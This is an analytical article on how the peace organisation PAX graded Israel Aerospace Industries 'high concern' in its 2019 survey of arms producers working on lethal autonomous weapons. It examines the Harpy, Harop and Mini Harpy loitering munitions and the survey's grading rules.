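# How PAX assessed Israel Aerospace Industries in its reports on autonomous weapons

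## PAX, Israel Aerospace Industries and the reports

In November 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX rated Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), an Israeli state-owned arms and aerospace company, "high concern" in a survey of 50 arms producers and their work on lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. PAX rated 29 other companies "high concern", 16 "medium concern" and four "best practice". *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) explained the rating of IAI and nine other high-concern companies together, stating that they worked on the technologies most relevant to such weapons and had no clear policy on how to keep the weapons under meaningful human control.

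That reason combines a claim about what IAI builds with a claim about what it has been willing to say about its policy, and the two need different evidence. A company could answer the complaint about policy with a one-page statement and keep building the same weapons.

### PAX and the campaign for a ban

PAX is based in Utrecht and describes its work as protecting civilians against acts of war, ending armed violence and building peace. It co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants an international treaty to ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons. By late October 2019, the coalition had 129 civil society organisations in 60 countries. PAX wants governments to agree on the ban before such weapons are in general use.

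PAX's main objection to autonomous weapons is ethical. Slijper (2017) wrote in *Where to draw the line* that a machine should never make life-or-death decisions, because handing them over offends human dignity and outsources morality. On legal grounds, PAX doubts that a weapon could reliably tell a civilian from a soldier or judge whether an attack's harm to civilians is proportionate, and it asks who would answer for an unlawful killing. On security, it fears that governments would go to war more readily with fewer of their own troops at risk, and that cheap weapons needing no rare materials would end up with terrorists and warlords.

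Slijper also gave the military case for autonomy. Armed forces want weapons that react faster than the enemy's, keep soldiers out of danger, and can work for long periods where remote control is impossible. The last aim is awkward for PAX, because autonomous weapons are most useful where it is hardest for a person to stay in control.

PAX assesses companies as an advocate. It had decided that these weapons should be illegal before it wrote to any arms producer, and it gave companies credit for committing to the position it campaigns for. Its advocacy is no reason to distrust its facts. Slijper worked from company websites and the military press, with notes that a reader can follow up, and PAX hired Armament Research Services, a technical intelligence consultancy, to review the technical basis of the 2017 paper. But "concern" in the grade means PAX's concern, which a government that buys these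 weapons may not share.

### What IAI is and what it sells

IAI described itself in its 2025 results as a wholly owned government company. That may soon change, because its chairman, Boaz Levy, said in October 2026 that a first offering of shares would come within a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries IPO will launch within a year, says board chairman*.

The company's sales rose from $6.1 billion in 2024 to about $7.4 billion in 2025, when exports made up 66 per cent of the total. Its best-known products are the Arrow and Barak 8 missiles, the Heron drones and the Ofek spy satellites, and it also has a civil and military aviation business. Sales continued to grow in 2026, reaching about $6.6 billion in the first nine months, and the order backlog reached a record $35.6 billion, or nearly five years of work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace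 Industry reaches record profits, despite Defense Ministry debt*.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes a yearly list of the 100 largest arms companies, uses a narrower measure, "arms revenues". *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines these as revenues from selling military goods and services to military customers. IAI ranked 32nd in the world by that measure in 2025, with $6.41 billion, or 87 per cent of its total revenue, according to NEWSru.co.il's *SIPRI* (2026). That is about a sixth of the $39 billion that the nine Middle Eastern companies on the list together earned.

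The weapons that interested PAX are one part of this business. IAI gives no separate sales figure for them in its 2025 results, so its size is a poor guide to how much it depends on them. In November 2026, seven years after PAX made its assessment, The Jerusalem Post reported that IAI had recently appointed a vice president for artificial intelligence who answers directly to the chief executive. It quoted Levy as saying that a dedicated body manages the risks of the technology, among other duties.

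### What PAX means by a lethal autonomous weapon

In *Slippery Slope*, Slijper defined lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. Because the definition covers only selecting and attacking targets, it excludes a drone that flies itself to the battlefield, as long as people keep control over what it attacks. PAX does not object in principle to military AI that handles take-off, landing, navigation or refuelling.

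The term "meaningful human control" causes difficulty because it has no agreed legal definition. Slijper acknowledged that companies may well build in enough human control, but said it is often unclear what this entails. He showed how much PAX expects when he objected to a statement by BAE Systems, the British arms company, that there needs to be "human input" over the use of force. He said "input" suggests a more distant and limited role than "control".

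The older phrase "human in the loop", which PAX often wrote as "man in the loop", means that a person must approve an attack before it happens. In 2017 Slijper used it to distinguish "automated" from "autonomous" weapons. An automated weapon assists an operator who keeps meaningful control over identifying, selecting and attacking targets, while an autonomous weapon does these things independently. Slijper added that there was no formal agreement on the distinction, and that some manufacturers called their products autonomous when they were only automated, or the reverse.

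PAX at that time came close to treating a human in the loop and meaningful human control as the same thing, but a person can be in the loop without having meaningful control. For example, someone who has three seconds to press "approve" based on a blurred picture is in the loop but probably has little control.

The THeMIS, a tracked ground vehicle from the Estonian company Milrem, is an example of a weapon on the acceptable side of PAX's line. Other companies have mounted machine guns and missiles on it. Slijper wrote in 2019 that two soldiers had to operate it, from within sight of the vehicle and no more than 100 metres away. Milrem told PAX that it was developing autonomy only for driving, so that the vehicle could travel between set points and avoid obstacles. Slijper judged the THeMIS to be far from a lethal autonomous weapon.

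A clear hypothetical example of a weapon that crosses the line is a small drone that someone releases over a town and that uses facial recognition to find and kill a person without anyone approving the attack. Slijper warned of cheap drones with this ability, but PAX did not say that any product on the market had crossed the line. In both papers Slijper expressly declined to draw conclusions about how autonomous the listed weapons were, and in 2019 he explained that companies do not publish all the technical information. This reservation also applies to IAI's weapons.

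The Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile from the European manufacturer MBDA, shows why he had reason to be careful. It receives a target area instead of a single target, then searches that area for objects of a type its users have set beforehand. SIPRI researchers, whom Slijper quoted, wrote that the missile has no human-in-the-loop mode once launched. Yet people chose the area and the type of target, and PAX's definition does not settle whether that counts as meaningful human control.

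Most of the IAI products in PAX's reports are loitering munitions, which raise the same problem of human control. A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a guided missile that circles over an area until it finds a target or an operator gives it one, then dives into the target. The wait can strengthen human control, because an operator with a camera feed has more time to assess the target and call off the attack than the crew of an ordinary missile has. But it can also weaken that control if the weapon uses its own sensors to find and select targets. IAI has sold both kinds. The Harpy attacks radars on its own after launch, while the Harop has a person in the loop.

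Slijper considered loitering munitions especially likely to end up operating without meaningful human control, and wrote that they and some other aerial weapons were "just one step away" from doing so. This is a forecast about the whole class of weapons, which is a weaker claim than a finding that a particular munition already operates that way.

### The reports in order

PAX published *Where to draw the line* in November 2017, timed to the first formal United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The report catalogued weapons that can select and attack targets with automated functions, in order to show the trend towards autonomy. The Harpy and the Harop were the first two entries. Slijper described the products and named their makers but did not grade the companies. A companion paper on the positions of European countries came out at the same time.

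In 2019 PAX began a series of four reports called Reprogramming War, each on a different group that might help to develop lethal autonomous weapons. *State of AI* (May 2019) covered states' military use of artificial intelligence. *Don't be Evil?* (August 2019) surveyed technology companies' positions on the weapons. *Slippery Slope* (November 2019), the report that graded IAI, examined the arms industry. Its stated goal was to inform the debate with facts about current developments. PAX devoted the fourth report to universities and research institutes, whose work can contribute to weapons at an earlier stage.

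PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, a blog post on the August report, explains that the series was meant not only to inform but also to raise awareness in the private sector and get companies to adopt policies that would keep their work out of lethal autonomous weapons. For the August report, PAX also surveyed 50 companies and classed 21 of them as "high concern". Its report on the arms industry three months later put 30 companies in that category.

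### Why PAX turned to companies

PAX consistently directed its main demand at governments. In 2017 Slijper said that states must draw a clear line to guarantee meaningful human control over the use of force. PAX's companion paper, *Keeping Control* (2017), urged them to do so as soon as possible, because the technology was moving fast and diplomacy tends to be slow.

Slijper also doubted that some states' reluctance to approve such weapons would stop manufacturers from developing the technology. If that is right, campaigners who speak only to diplomats may get their treaty after companies have already designed and sold the weapons. By 2019 PAX was therefore asking producers to act in the meantime. Slijper argued that producers should state publicly what limits they observe, since they develop the weapons and supply them to armed forces, and people debating limits need this information.

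Product descriptions were an unreliable guide to a weapon's autonomy, which was a practical reason to ask companies for a policy. For years arms makers had used "autonomous" as a selling point. Slijper observed that once the weapons became controversial, companies began to change the language on their websites, and that many now mentioned a human in the loop. A company may thus exaggerate a weapon's autonomy in one year's brochure and play it down in another's without changing the weapon. A published policy at least gives employees, customers and campaigners something to hold the company to, but someone working from public information still has only the company's word and cannot check the policy against the software.

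PAX also thought that company statements would build a norm, because the more producers declared that people must control the selection and attack of targets, the harder it would become to do otherwise. It had some encouragement from the German industry association BDI, which said in early 2019 that the final decision to use a weapon against humans must not be left to a machine, and called on the German government to press for a binding ban. Among technology companies, the Russian firm VisionLabs had also told PAX that its contracts prohibit military use of its products, and the Japanese group SoftBank had said that it had no weapons business.

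An arms producer cannot give SoftBank's answer, because it has to say how much autonomy it will allow in the weapons it makes. Such a policy is harder to write, and the company may lose sales if customers want more autonomy than the policy allows. Slijper did not present voluntary policies as enough. Without a ban, he expected an arms race to push less responsible companies to remove the human from the decision.

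The Israeli government, which would have to sign any treaty, also owns IAI, so the demands on companies and on states overlap in this case. IAI may therefore be less free than a private producer to announce a limit that the government has not accepted. PAX made no allowance for this and sent IAI the same two questions as the other 49 companies.

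## What PAX recorded about IAI's weapons

In 2017, two years before it graded IAI, PAX described three of the company's weapons: the Harpy, the Harop and a ground vehicle called RoBattle. By November 2019, Slijper had added three more loitering munitions, the Mini Harpy, the Green Dragon and the Rotem. The table combines the two accounts.

| Product | What it is | Figures PAX gave | What PAX recorded about human control |
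|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Ground-launched loitering munition that attacks radars | 2.1 m long, 15 kg warhead, nine hours' flight | IAI's own phrase: a "fire and forget" autonomous weapon |
| Harop | Slightly larger successor that attacks any identified target | 2.5 m long, 15 kg warhead, six hours' flight, 1,000 km range | Man in the loop, with an abort function |
| Mini Harpy | Small munition that combines features of the other two | 100 km range, 120 minutes' flight | Operator control until the last moment |
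| Green Dragon | Small electric munition launched from canisters on vehicles or boats | None | Operator picks targets on a tablet and can abort before impact |
| Rotem | Family of quadcopter loitering munitions | None | Nothing |
| RoBattle | Six-wheeled ground vehicle that can carry machine guns | None | "Several levels" of autonomy, but remotely controlled weapons |

Of these weapons, the Harpy requires the least human involvement. Its crew launches it from a vehicle behind the battle zone, and it then searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source. In 2017, Slijper described how much of this a person controls only by quoting IAI's 2015 brochure. He listed China, India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey as buyers.

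PAX had to infer slightly more about the Harop from IAI's material. IAI advertised an "abort attack capability", which PAX took to mean that a soldier could technically step in to prevent an unintended attack. IAI also advertised "autonomous platform operation", but this may mean only that the Harop flies itself, and PAX does not object to autonomous flight.

RoBattle first appeared at a French arms fair in 2016, and PAX knew of no buyers. *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019) quotes an IAI vice-president who, speaking of IAI's ground robots in general, said they could switch from remote control to "a fully autonomous mode", in which they act on their sensors and on instructions people gave them before the mission. The vice-president, as quoted, did not say whether the robots could fire weapons in this mode.

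The six products differ widely in how much control a person has over them. Yet the company table in *Slippery Slope* lists five of them, all but the Rotem, under "Examples of autonomous systems". By the distinction Slijper drew in 2017, a vehicle whose guns a person fires remotely is at most "automated". A reader of the table alone would think that IAI made five autonomous weapons, but the text comes close to supporting this only for the Harpy.

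### The Mini Harpy and who selects the target

IAI unveiled the Mini Harpy in February 2019, before an air show in Bangalore. In its press release, IAI (2019) said it had designed the weapon to give operators "control up to the last moment", including the power to stop an attack at any stage. Boaz Levy, who then ran IAI's missile and space division, described in the release a weapon that loiters "waiting for the target to appear" and then destroys it "within seconds".

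The two statements can both be true because they are about different parts of an attack. Before launch, people choose an area and a kind of target. Over the area, the munition's sensors detect a candidate, and either a person or the software decides whether it is the target. The munition then dives, and someone may still be able to call it off until it hits. In promising control, IAI guaranteed this last chance to stop the attack, while Levy was talking about the earlier steps.

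At least two designs would fit both statements. In one, the operator sees a vehicle on a video feed, marks it as the target and can still call off the attack during the dive. In the other, the munition detects a signal that matches its instructions and dives without the operator's approval, though the operator has a few seconds to stop it. If the operator looks away or the radio link fails at the wrong moment, only the second weapon attacks.

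IAI did not say in the release which of these it had built. It wrote that "upon detection" the system locks on to the threat and attacks it, without mentioning a person in between, but it also listed high-quality video for the operator among the weapon's features. A power to abort is therefore weaker evidence of human control than it sounds. In the usual strict sense, a human in the loop must approve an attack beforehand, not just be able to veto it. PAX used the phrase more loosely when it listed the Harop as having a man in the loop and pointed to the abort function.

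Slijper quoted both statements in the body of *Slippery Slope* without resolving the tension between them. In the executive summary, which more people read, he quoted only Levy's.

Slijper cited the Janes defence news article *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, which describes a weapon that can lock on to radars, as the Harpy does, and that also has "man-in-the-loop electro-optical guidance", meaning that a person steers it by camera. This suggests that the amount of human control depends on which sensor is in use.

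IAI has since been more explicit, and its current product page for the Mini Harpy offers "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". IAI's brochure *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types", and also a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. So users of the weapon now on sale can apparently choose either mode. The brochure's wording also makes it harder to assume that the autonomous mode is only for radars, though sales material is weak evidence of exactly what the software will attack without human involvement.

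### How far the product evidence goes

Most of what PAX recorded about human control in these weapons originated with IAI. The 2019 entries cite two brochures, the company's web pages and press release, and articles in Jane's, Aviation Week and The Jerusalem Post, but no test report or technical manual. Such sources are probably good enough for a warhead's weight. Human control is harder to establish from them because it depends on software settings and on an army's rules for using the weapon, which buyers and sellers have little reason to publish.

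Besides warning about the word "autonomous", Slijper noted in 2017 that arms makers like to advertise products still under development, some of which may never enter use. He drew no conclusions about the actual level of human control, so PAX's entries are best read as a record of how IAI described its weapons.

Slijper had seen companies begin to stress human control, but IAI's later wording does not follow that trend. IAI still calls the Harpy "Fully Autonomous" on its product page, and its brochure *HARPY NG* (2025) describes the newer version as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and as "Fire and Forget". For the Mini Harpy, IAI moved away from stressing human control. Its 2019 release emphasised the operator and did not use the word "autonomous", but the present page advertises full autonomy. A likely reason is that customers who hunt air defences expect the enemy to jam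 their radio links and want a weapon that works without them.

PAX lists the Mini Harpy's endurance as 120 minutes, which matches IAI's 2019 announcement. IAI now gives "at least 80 minutes" on its product page and one hour in its 2025 brochure. The company may have changed the design or how it measures endurance.

### The Harop in other studies

Work by people who were not campaigning for a ban provides a better test of PAX's descriptions. In the SIPRI study *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) identified only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack targets with complete autonomy after launch. All four were Israeli, and three were IAI's: the Harpy, the Harpy NG and the Harop.

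The study thus agrees with PAX about the Harpy but not about the Harop, for which PAX recorded only a man in the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the Harop has two modes. In the autonomous mode, it flies to a preset area, switches on a seeker that detects radars, and attacks those it finds. It may be programmed to move on to secondary targets if its primary targets are absent. In the other mode, it searches with optical and infrared sensors under the supervision of an operator, who can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Armed forces seem to prefer the supervised mode for targets such as armoured vehicles and to reserve the autonomous mode for air defences.

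In 2019, Slijper cited the pages of the SIPRI study that list the Harop among the four autonomous munitions. But he cited them for the Orbiter 1K, which another Israeli company makes, and reported that it could operate in complete autonomy. He kept his 2017 description of the Harop, so PAX understated the evidence for its own concern about that weapon.

In the same study, Boulanin and Verbruggen explained that "autonomous" in missile terminology often means only that a missile can find a target that people have already assigned to it. That sense does not fit the Harpy, because its users assign it an area and a type of target, and the weapon finds the particular radar.

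Liran Antebi, a researcher at the Israeli think tank INSS, takes much the same view of the Harop from a very different political position. In *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Antebi (2018) advised Israel to protect its freedom to develop such systems and saw no reason for it to support a pre-emptive ban. Antebi therefore had little motive to exaggerate the Harop's autonomy, but wrote that it could find and strike a target "with no human intervention", and gave attacks on radars as an example.

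Antebi added that most Israeli loitering munitions need a person to select the target and decide to attack, and that armed forces generally keep someone involved even when a system could operate without one. PAX's short entries lack this qualification. Practice varies between the countries that use these weapons, so how a Harop is used depends largely on the army that buys it, as well as on the capabilities IAI gives it.

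It is hard to establish from outside whether a Harop attacked autonomously. In April 2016, Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh and hit, among other targets, a bus full of volunteers. Boulanin and Verbruggen, relying on an Azerbaijani defence website, wrote that the operators had reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode. Antebi put the dead at seven and wrote that some people consider them the first victims of a "killer robot", but that nobody knew whether the Harop had been operating autonomously. If the website was right, a person approved or at least supervised the attack on the bus.

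### Radars and people

Many people who work on these weapons would object that the Harpy is a poor example of a killer robot. It homes on a radar's signal, which is much simpler than judging whether a figure on a screen is a soldier or a farmer, and its users can program in advance which signals to look for. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote that in autonomous mode these munitions behave very much like anti-radiation missiles, an established type of weapon that also homes on radars. They expected a large majority of states and civil society experts to find most of the existing systems they studied unproblematic. Slijper conceded that some of the weapons in his 2019 report had been in use for years without causing major legal or ethical problems.

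Governments sometimes draw a similar line between objects and people. Slijper and colleagues wrote that the US defence department's 2012 policy did not allow human-supervised autonomous weapons to select humans as targets. Antebi wrote that Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, acts against "materiel" and not personnel.

This is a good argument against treating the Harpy and a face-recognising drone as the same thing, but it does not settle whether the Harpy is under meaningful human control. Radars have crews, and a mobile one may be parked beside a block of flats. The weapon can detect a radar's signal but not the people nearby, whom a commander has to consider when judging whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. The Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, so the situation may also change a good deal after the commander makes that judgement. The objection to the weapon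 is therefore much stronger when an army uses it over a city than over empty desert, where the objection is weak.

Germany, Britain and the United States all cancelled autonomous loitering munitions during development. Boulanin and Verbruggen named controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason, alongside cost and technical problems. They also reported that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

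PAX's definition makes no exception for weapons that attack radars, so it covers the Harpy unless choosing the area and target type before launch counts as enough control. PAX never said whether it does in the Harpy's case. PAX's main ethical objection, that a machine should not decide who lives or dies, applies less directly to a weapon that attacks radars than to one that attacks people.

The radar argument is weaker for the Mini Harpy, which IAI sells for use against "emitting and non-emitting targets". A target that emits nothing has to be found by camera. It could be a truck with people in it, and without an operator, the software would have to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

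## How the survey produced a "high concern" grade

Slijper declined to judge how autonomous IAI's weapons were, so he based the company's grade on a judgement that it worked on relevant weapons and on its response to a two-question survey.

### Fifty companies and two questions

Slijper began his list of 50 companies with the 12 that both SIPRI and the trade publication Defense News ranked among the world's 20 largest arms producers. He then added companies from lower down the two top-100 lists that were active in unmanned systems and increasingly autonomous weapons. Finally, he added about a dozen smaller firms that made relevant niche products. IAI was not one of the original 12, so Slijper presumably added it in the second step because of what it makes. He chose most of the 50 for their products, so the share of high-concern companies in the survey is a poor guide to the arms industry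 as a whole.

PAX first asked each company whether it was currently researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them, and let it answer yes, no or "prefer not to answer". PAX then asked whether the company had a position or policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to such weapons, and invited it to share the policy or explain why it had none. PAX defined lethal autonomous weapons but did not define "meaningful human control". A company that makes a weapon like the Harpy therefore had to decide whether choosing a search area before launch was enough control to justify a "no".

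Eleven companies replied, and eight of them answered the questions. European companies replied much more often than American ones. Of the 16 American companies on the list, only Northrop Grumman responded. Four of China's largest arms producers may never have seen the questions, because the only public email addresses Slijper could find for them did not work.

IAI received the survey but declined to answer it, writing on 25 September 2019 that "at this point we will not take part". Slijper recorded in his table that the company had chosen not to participate, and he reported no reason for the refusal. Elbit, another Israeli arms company, had told PAX on 24 September that it could not go beyond its published information. IAI still had some time to change its mind, since PAX used a reply from BAE Systems that arrived on 14 October.

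### The grading rule

Slijper graded companies on three criteria: whether they were developing technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether they worked on increasingly autonomous weapons, and whether they had committed to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons. He did not weight the criteria or award points. He explained how the criteria led to a grade both in the key to his table and, in different words, in the executive summary.

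| Grade | Rule in the table's key | Rule in the executive summary | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Explained in its reply how it ensures human control | Replied with a clear position or policy that keeps a human in the loop | 4 |
| Medium concern | Worked on relevant autonomous weapons technologies and explained in its reply how it ensures human control; or was not known to work on them and did not reply | None | 16 |
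| High concern | Worked on relevant autonomous weapons technologies and did not reply in a meaningful way | Worked on increasingly autonomous weapons, appeared to have no policy, and did not reply in a meaningful way | 30 |

IAI was of high concern under either wording because it made loitering munitions and had refused to answer. Slijper also found no company policy that might have earned it a better grade under the summary's wording.

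IAI's promise of operator control over the Mini Harpy did not affect the company's grade, because Slijper did not treat the promise as a policy. That was reasonable, since a promise about one munition does not limit what IAI builds next, and IAI was advertising the Harpy as autonomous at the same time. But an abort function built into a weapon is arguably better evidence of human control than a general policy statement, and under PAX's rule only the statement could improve a company's grade.

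The grades depended on which products PAX judged relevant, as well as on companies' replies. Of the 11 companies that replied, four earned "best practice" and at least two, IAI and Elbit, were of high concern. At most five could therefore have been of medium concern, so at least 11 of the 16 medium-concern companies did not reply. According to the key, a company that did not reply could avoid a high-concern grade only if PAX did not know it to be working on relevant technologies. Yet Slijper listed examples of "autonomous systems" for 49 of the 50 companies. He must have decided that some of those systems were not relevant, but he did not explain how. This is unlikely to have affected IAI's grade, because the Harpy is relevant on any sensible reading.

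### What a different reply might have earned IAI

IAI could not change its products in the weeks before publication, but it could have answered the survey. The grades of companies that did answer give a fairly good idea of how this would have affected IAI's grade.

Northrop Grumman told PAX that it was not developing weapons that could select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It admitted that it had no specific policy on the subject and referred PAX to its human rights policy. Slijper did not include it among the four best-practice companies, and of the five largest arms producers, he put only Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon in the high-concern group. Northrop Grumman was therefore of medium concern, which means its reply was enough to avoid a high-concern grade even though it had no specific policy.

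IAI could perhaps have sent a similar denial in good faith. Susi Snyder wrote for PAX that lethal autonomous weapons "do not yet exist" in *Input to the Ethics Committee on the Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion* (2019), submitted that December to the council that advises Norway's government pension fund on ethics. The Harpy had existed since at least the 1990s, when China bought it, so PAX evidently did not count it as a lethal autonomous weapon. By PAX's own standard, then, IAI was not producing such weapons. But PAX had also asked about research, development and key components, and outsiders cannot know what IAI could truthfully have said about those. PAX might also have found a bare denial less convincing from the maker of the Harpy than from Northrop Grumman. It is hard to be sure, because Slijper never defined a "meaningful" reply.

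QinetiQ, a British company, earned "best practice" with a more substantial answer. It said its ethics committee had developed, and its main board had approved, a policy that bans developing any system that can fire a weapon without human intervention. It added that when an army mounts a weapon on a QinetiQ ground robot, only trained military personnel could decide on targets and firing.

QinetiQ's ban suits a machine gun on a vehicle, where a person can decide on every burst of fire. It works less well for a loitering munition such as the Harpy. Because a person launches the Harpy, IAI could have adopted the same ban, counted the launch as firing, and kept selling the weapon unchanged. To actually address PAX's concern, IAI would have needed a policy on who selects the target after launch.

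The Italian company Leonardo also earned "best practice", and IAI could have copied its reply more easily. Leonardo denied researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons. It said its position was in line with standards for a human in the loop and for a human *on* the loop. Having a human on the loop usually means that a weapon can attack without approval while a person supervises it and can step in. IAI was already advertising that an operator could abort attacks by the Harop and the Mini Harpy, so it could have said much the same as Leonardo about those two weapons, although not about the Harpy.

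A company apparently did not need to send a long reply to be classed as best practice. Slijper quoted a single sentence from Arquus, a French maker of armoured vehicles that belonged to Volvo, saying that weapons should always be under meaningful human control and should never open fire autonomously. Arquus was the third of the best-practice companies, and Milrem, the Estonian maker of the THeMIS, was the fourth.

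By contrast, Slijper put Elbit in the high-concern class with IAI even though Elbit had politely referred to its published information. To avoid that grade, a company had to say something about its position, not merely acknowledge the survey.

### Weaknesses of the rule

The grades only loosely tracked the autonomy of a company's weapons. Elbit and IAI were both graded "high concern", although the SkyStriker, the loitering munition Slijper listed for Elbit, was advertised by its maker as striking targets an operator has designated, while IAI's Harpy finds its own. Slijper gave Leonardo the best grade, even though he listed the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile with no human-in-the-loop mode after launch, among its autonomous systems. Leonardo owned a quarter of the Brimstone's maker, MBDA, as PAX pointed out in its submission to Norway. Slijper acknowledged that some best-practice companies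 might go on making weapons with a degree of autonomy, but explained that they had at least set out their positions.

PAX stated openly in its press release that it had rated the companies by their commitment not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. But "high concern" can be read as a judgment of the weapons themselves, particularly in a report that mostly describes weapons. A reader could easily conclude that IAI's products were more autonomous than those of a medium-concern company, which the grade alone does not establish.

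Slijper also seems to have relied on what companies told PAX in the survey even when they had said more elsewhere. In 2018 BAE Systems had told Facing Finance, a German civil society organisation, that there should always be a human in the loop for decisions to use lethal force. A year later it gave PAX only the statement about human "input" to which Slijper objected. Slijper quoted both statements and did not grade BAE "best practice". Thales, a French company, didn't get that grade either. Its chief executive had told journalists that it was "not that difficult to say no to killer robots", but its survey reply was a more general account of its principles for AI. PAX may have been right to worry when a company's later statement was weaker than its earlier one, but it is also possible that different people in the press office wrote the two statements.

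A company that works on relevant weapons and explains how it keeps people in control meets the key's definitions of both "medium concern" and "best practice". This was true of QinetiQ, which had worked on the Taranis combat drone. Slijper apparently separated the two classes by how clear a company's policy was, but he left this out of the key. Northrop Grumman also doesn't quite fit the definition of "medium concern", since it denied making lethal autonomous weapons but didn't explain how people control the weapons it does make.

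Slijper mentions the lack of a policy only in the summary, so a company that publishes a good policy but ignores surveys would be of high concern according to the key but not according to the summary. The rule is also harsh on companies that PAX could not reach. CASC, a Chinese state-owned company, was one of the four whose email addresses did not work, and Slijper named it among the high-concern companies alongside IAI. He disclosed the failed emails, but a reader who sees only the grades cannot tell a company that refused to answer from one that never got the questions.

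IAI made relevant weapons, received the questions, declined to answer them and had no policy that Slijper could find, so these problems do not invalidate its grade. They do make the grade less informative for comparing IAI with other companies.

### The earlier survey of technology companies

PAX had graded technology companies in a similar way in its August report. PAX's *Don't be evil?* page describes that report as a ranking based on public statements, policies and military contracts. Of the 50 companies, from 12 countries, PAX rated 21 "high concern", 22 "medium concern" and seven "best practice". It rated Google "best practice" because the company had published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons, and rated Amazon and Microsoft "high concern".

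PAX stated a slightly different rule in August. In *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, it rated a company of high concern if the company developed relevant technology, worked on military projects and had not yet committed itself to staying out of lethal autonomous weapons. The rule did not mention whether the company's reply was meaningful. Klare (2019), in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, described high-concern companies as those that worked on military uses of relevant technology and refused to take part in the survey, and medium-concern companies as those that answered and denied that their military work involved such weapons.

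Northrop Grumman, for example, would be of "medium concern" on Klare's description but probably of "high concern" on PAX's, because it replied that it did not make the weapons but did not promise not to work on them in future. IAI would be of high concern on both. An arms producer almost automatically meets the condition about military work, so the two totals, 21 and 30, are not a good measure of whether technology companies behave better than arms producers.

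### The case for grading companies on what they say

The best defence of PAX's approach is that outsiders cannot inspect a munition's software, so PAX had little to judge a company by except whether it would state a limit.

In *Don't Be Evil*, a Clingendael Spectator article about the technology survey, PAX had argued that companies should state their limits, both because an informed debate was needed and because a company without a policy might contribute to lethal autonomous weapons unintentionally. The second reason is a good one for a company that makes image-recognition software, which customers could put to many uses, but it is weaker for IAI, which designs complete weapons and knows what they are for. For IAI, a policy would be useful mainly as a commitment that others could hold it to.

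PAX also considered a refusal to engage a reason to act. In its submission to Norway, it recommended that the pension fund hold time-limited talks with companies likely to develop lethal autonomous weapons. If a company did not respond and the risk was high, the council should put it on the fund's exclusion or observation list. This is sensible advice for an investor, who can sell the shares without proving anything about the weapons.

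A company's failure to reply is much weaker evidence about the weapons themselves. Fifteen of the 16 American companies did not reply, and they made products as different as mine-hunting submarines and armed drones. A habit of ignoring campaigners' questionnaires explains that pattern better than a shared plan to remove people from decisions to kill. IAI and Elbit may likewise have declined to reply more because of Israeli secrecy about arms than because of any particular munition.

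Secrecy is only a partial excuse, though. PAX asked for a policy, which a company can describe without revealing how its seekers work, and eight arms producers that also have secrets to protect answered.

PAX could have learned more by asking more specific questions. In the submission to Norway, it explained that the person who judges whether an attack is lawful and ethical needs enough information about the situation on the ground, how the weapon functions and how the two interact. The weapon must also be reliable, predictable and understandable to its user. A survey based on these requirements might have asked IAI what a Harpy's crew knows about the area around a radar at the moment of attack. Fewer companies would probably have replied, but those that did would have found it much harder to answer without thinking about the actual weapon.

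Company policies can also change after grading. PAX has since acknowledged this in *When algorithms go to war*, a Privacy International report it worked on. A key finding is that technology and arms companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. A "best practice" grade from 2019 therefore does not reliably predict what a company will build now.

### IAI's answer to a researcher in 2015

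Four years before it turned PAX down, IAI had answered a researcher's questions about the Harpy and its successor. Saxon's doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), cites emails that IAI's corporate communications office sent on 29 June 2015. The office told Saxon that a man in the loop took part in every process of "target acquisition", and it denied that current systems had a loitering mode.

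Saxon compared these assurances with IAI's advertising for the Harpy, in which the company said the weapon operates autonomously and loiters for many hours while it detects and attacks radars. Saxon concluded that this technology had existed for several years, and that the last human decision about a Harpy is to launch it. The office may have counted the choice of target types before launch as "target acquisition", which would make its first statement easier to defend. Its denial that the weapons loiter is much harder to reconcile with the advertising.

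If IAI had sent PAX the sentence about a man in the loop in 2019, it would have looked much like Arquus's answer and might well have moved IAI out of the high-concern class, even though IAI's own publicity contradicted it. That is a serious objection to grading companies on their assurances. But Saxon could expose the contradiction only because IAI had given an answer, and by refusing to take part in 2019, IAI avoided giving PAX the same opportunity.

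## How campaigners used the grade

PAX published *Slippery Slope* in the second week of November 2019, as governments gathered in Geneva for the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons. Most people who knew of the survey probably heard about it from a press release, an opinion article or a news story, and what they learned about IAI depended heavily on which one they read.

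### From the report to the press release

Slijper quoted IAI's promise of operator control over the Mini Harpy in the body of his report but left it out of the executive summary. The summary quotes only IAI's line about a weapon that waits for its target and then destroys it, as one of two examples of loitering munitions that risk "crossing the line into lethal autonomous weapons". Slijper put IAI's words in quotation marks and attributed them to the company, so readers could at least see that a manufacturer was describing its own product.

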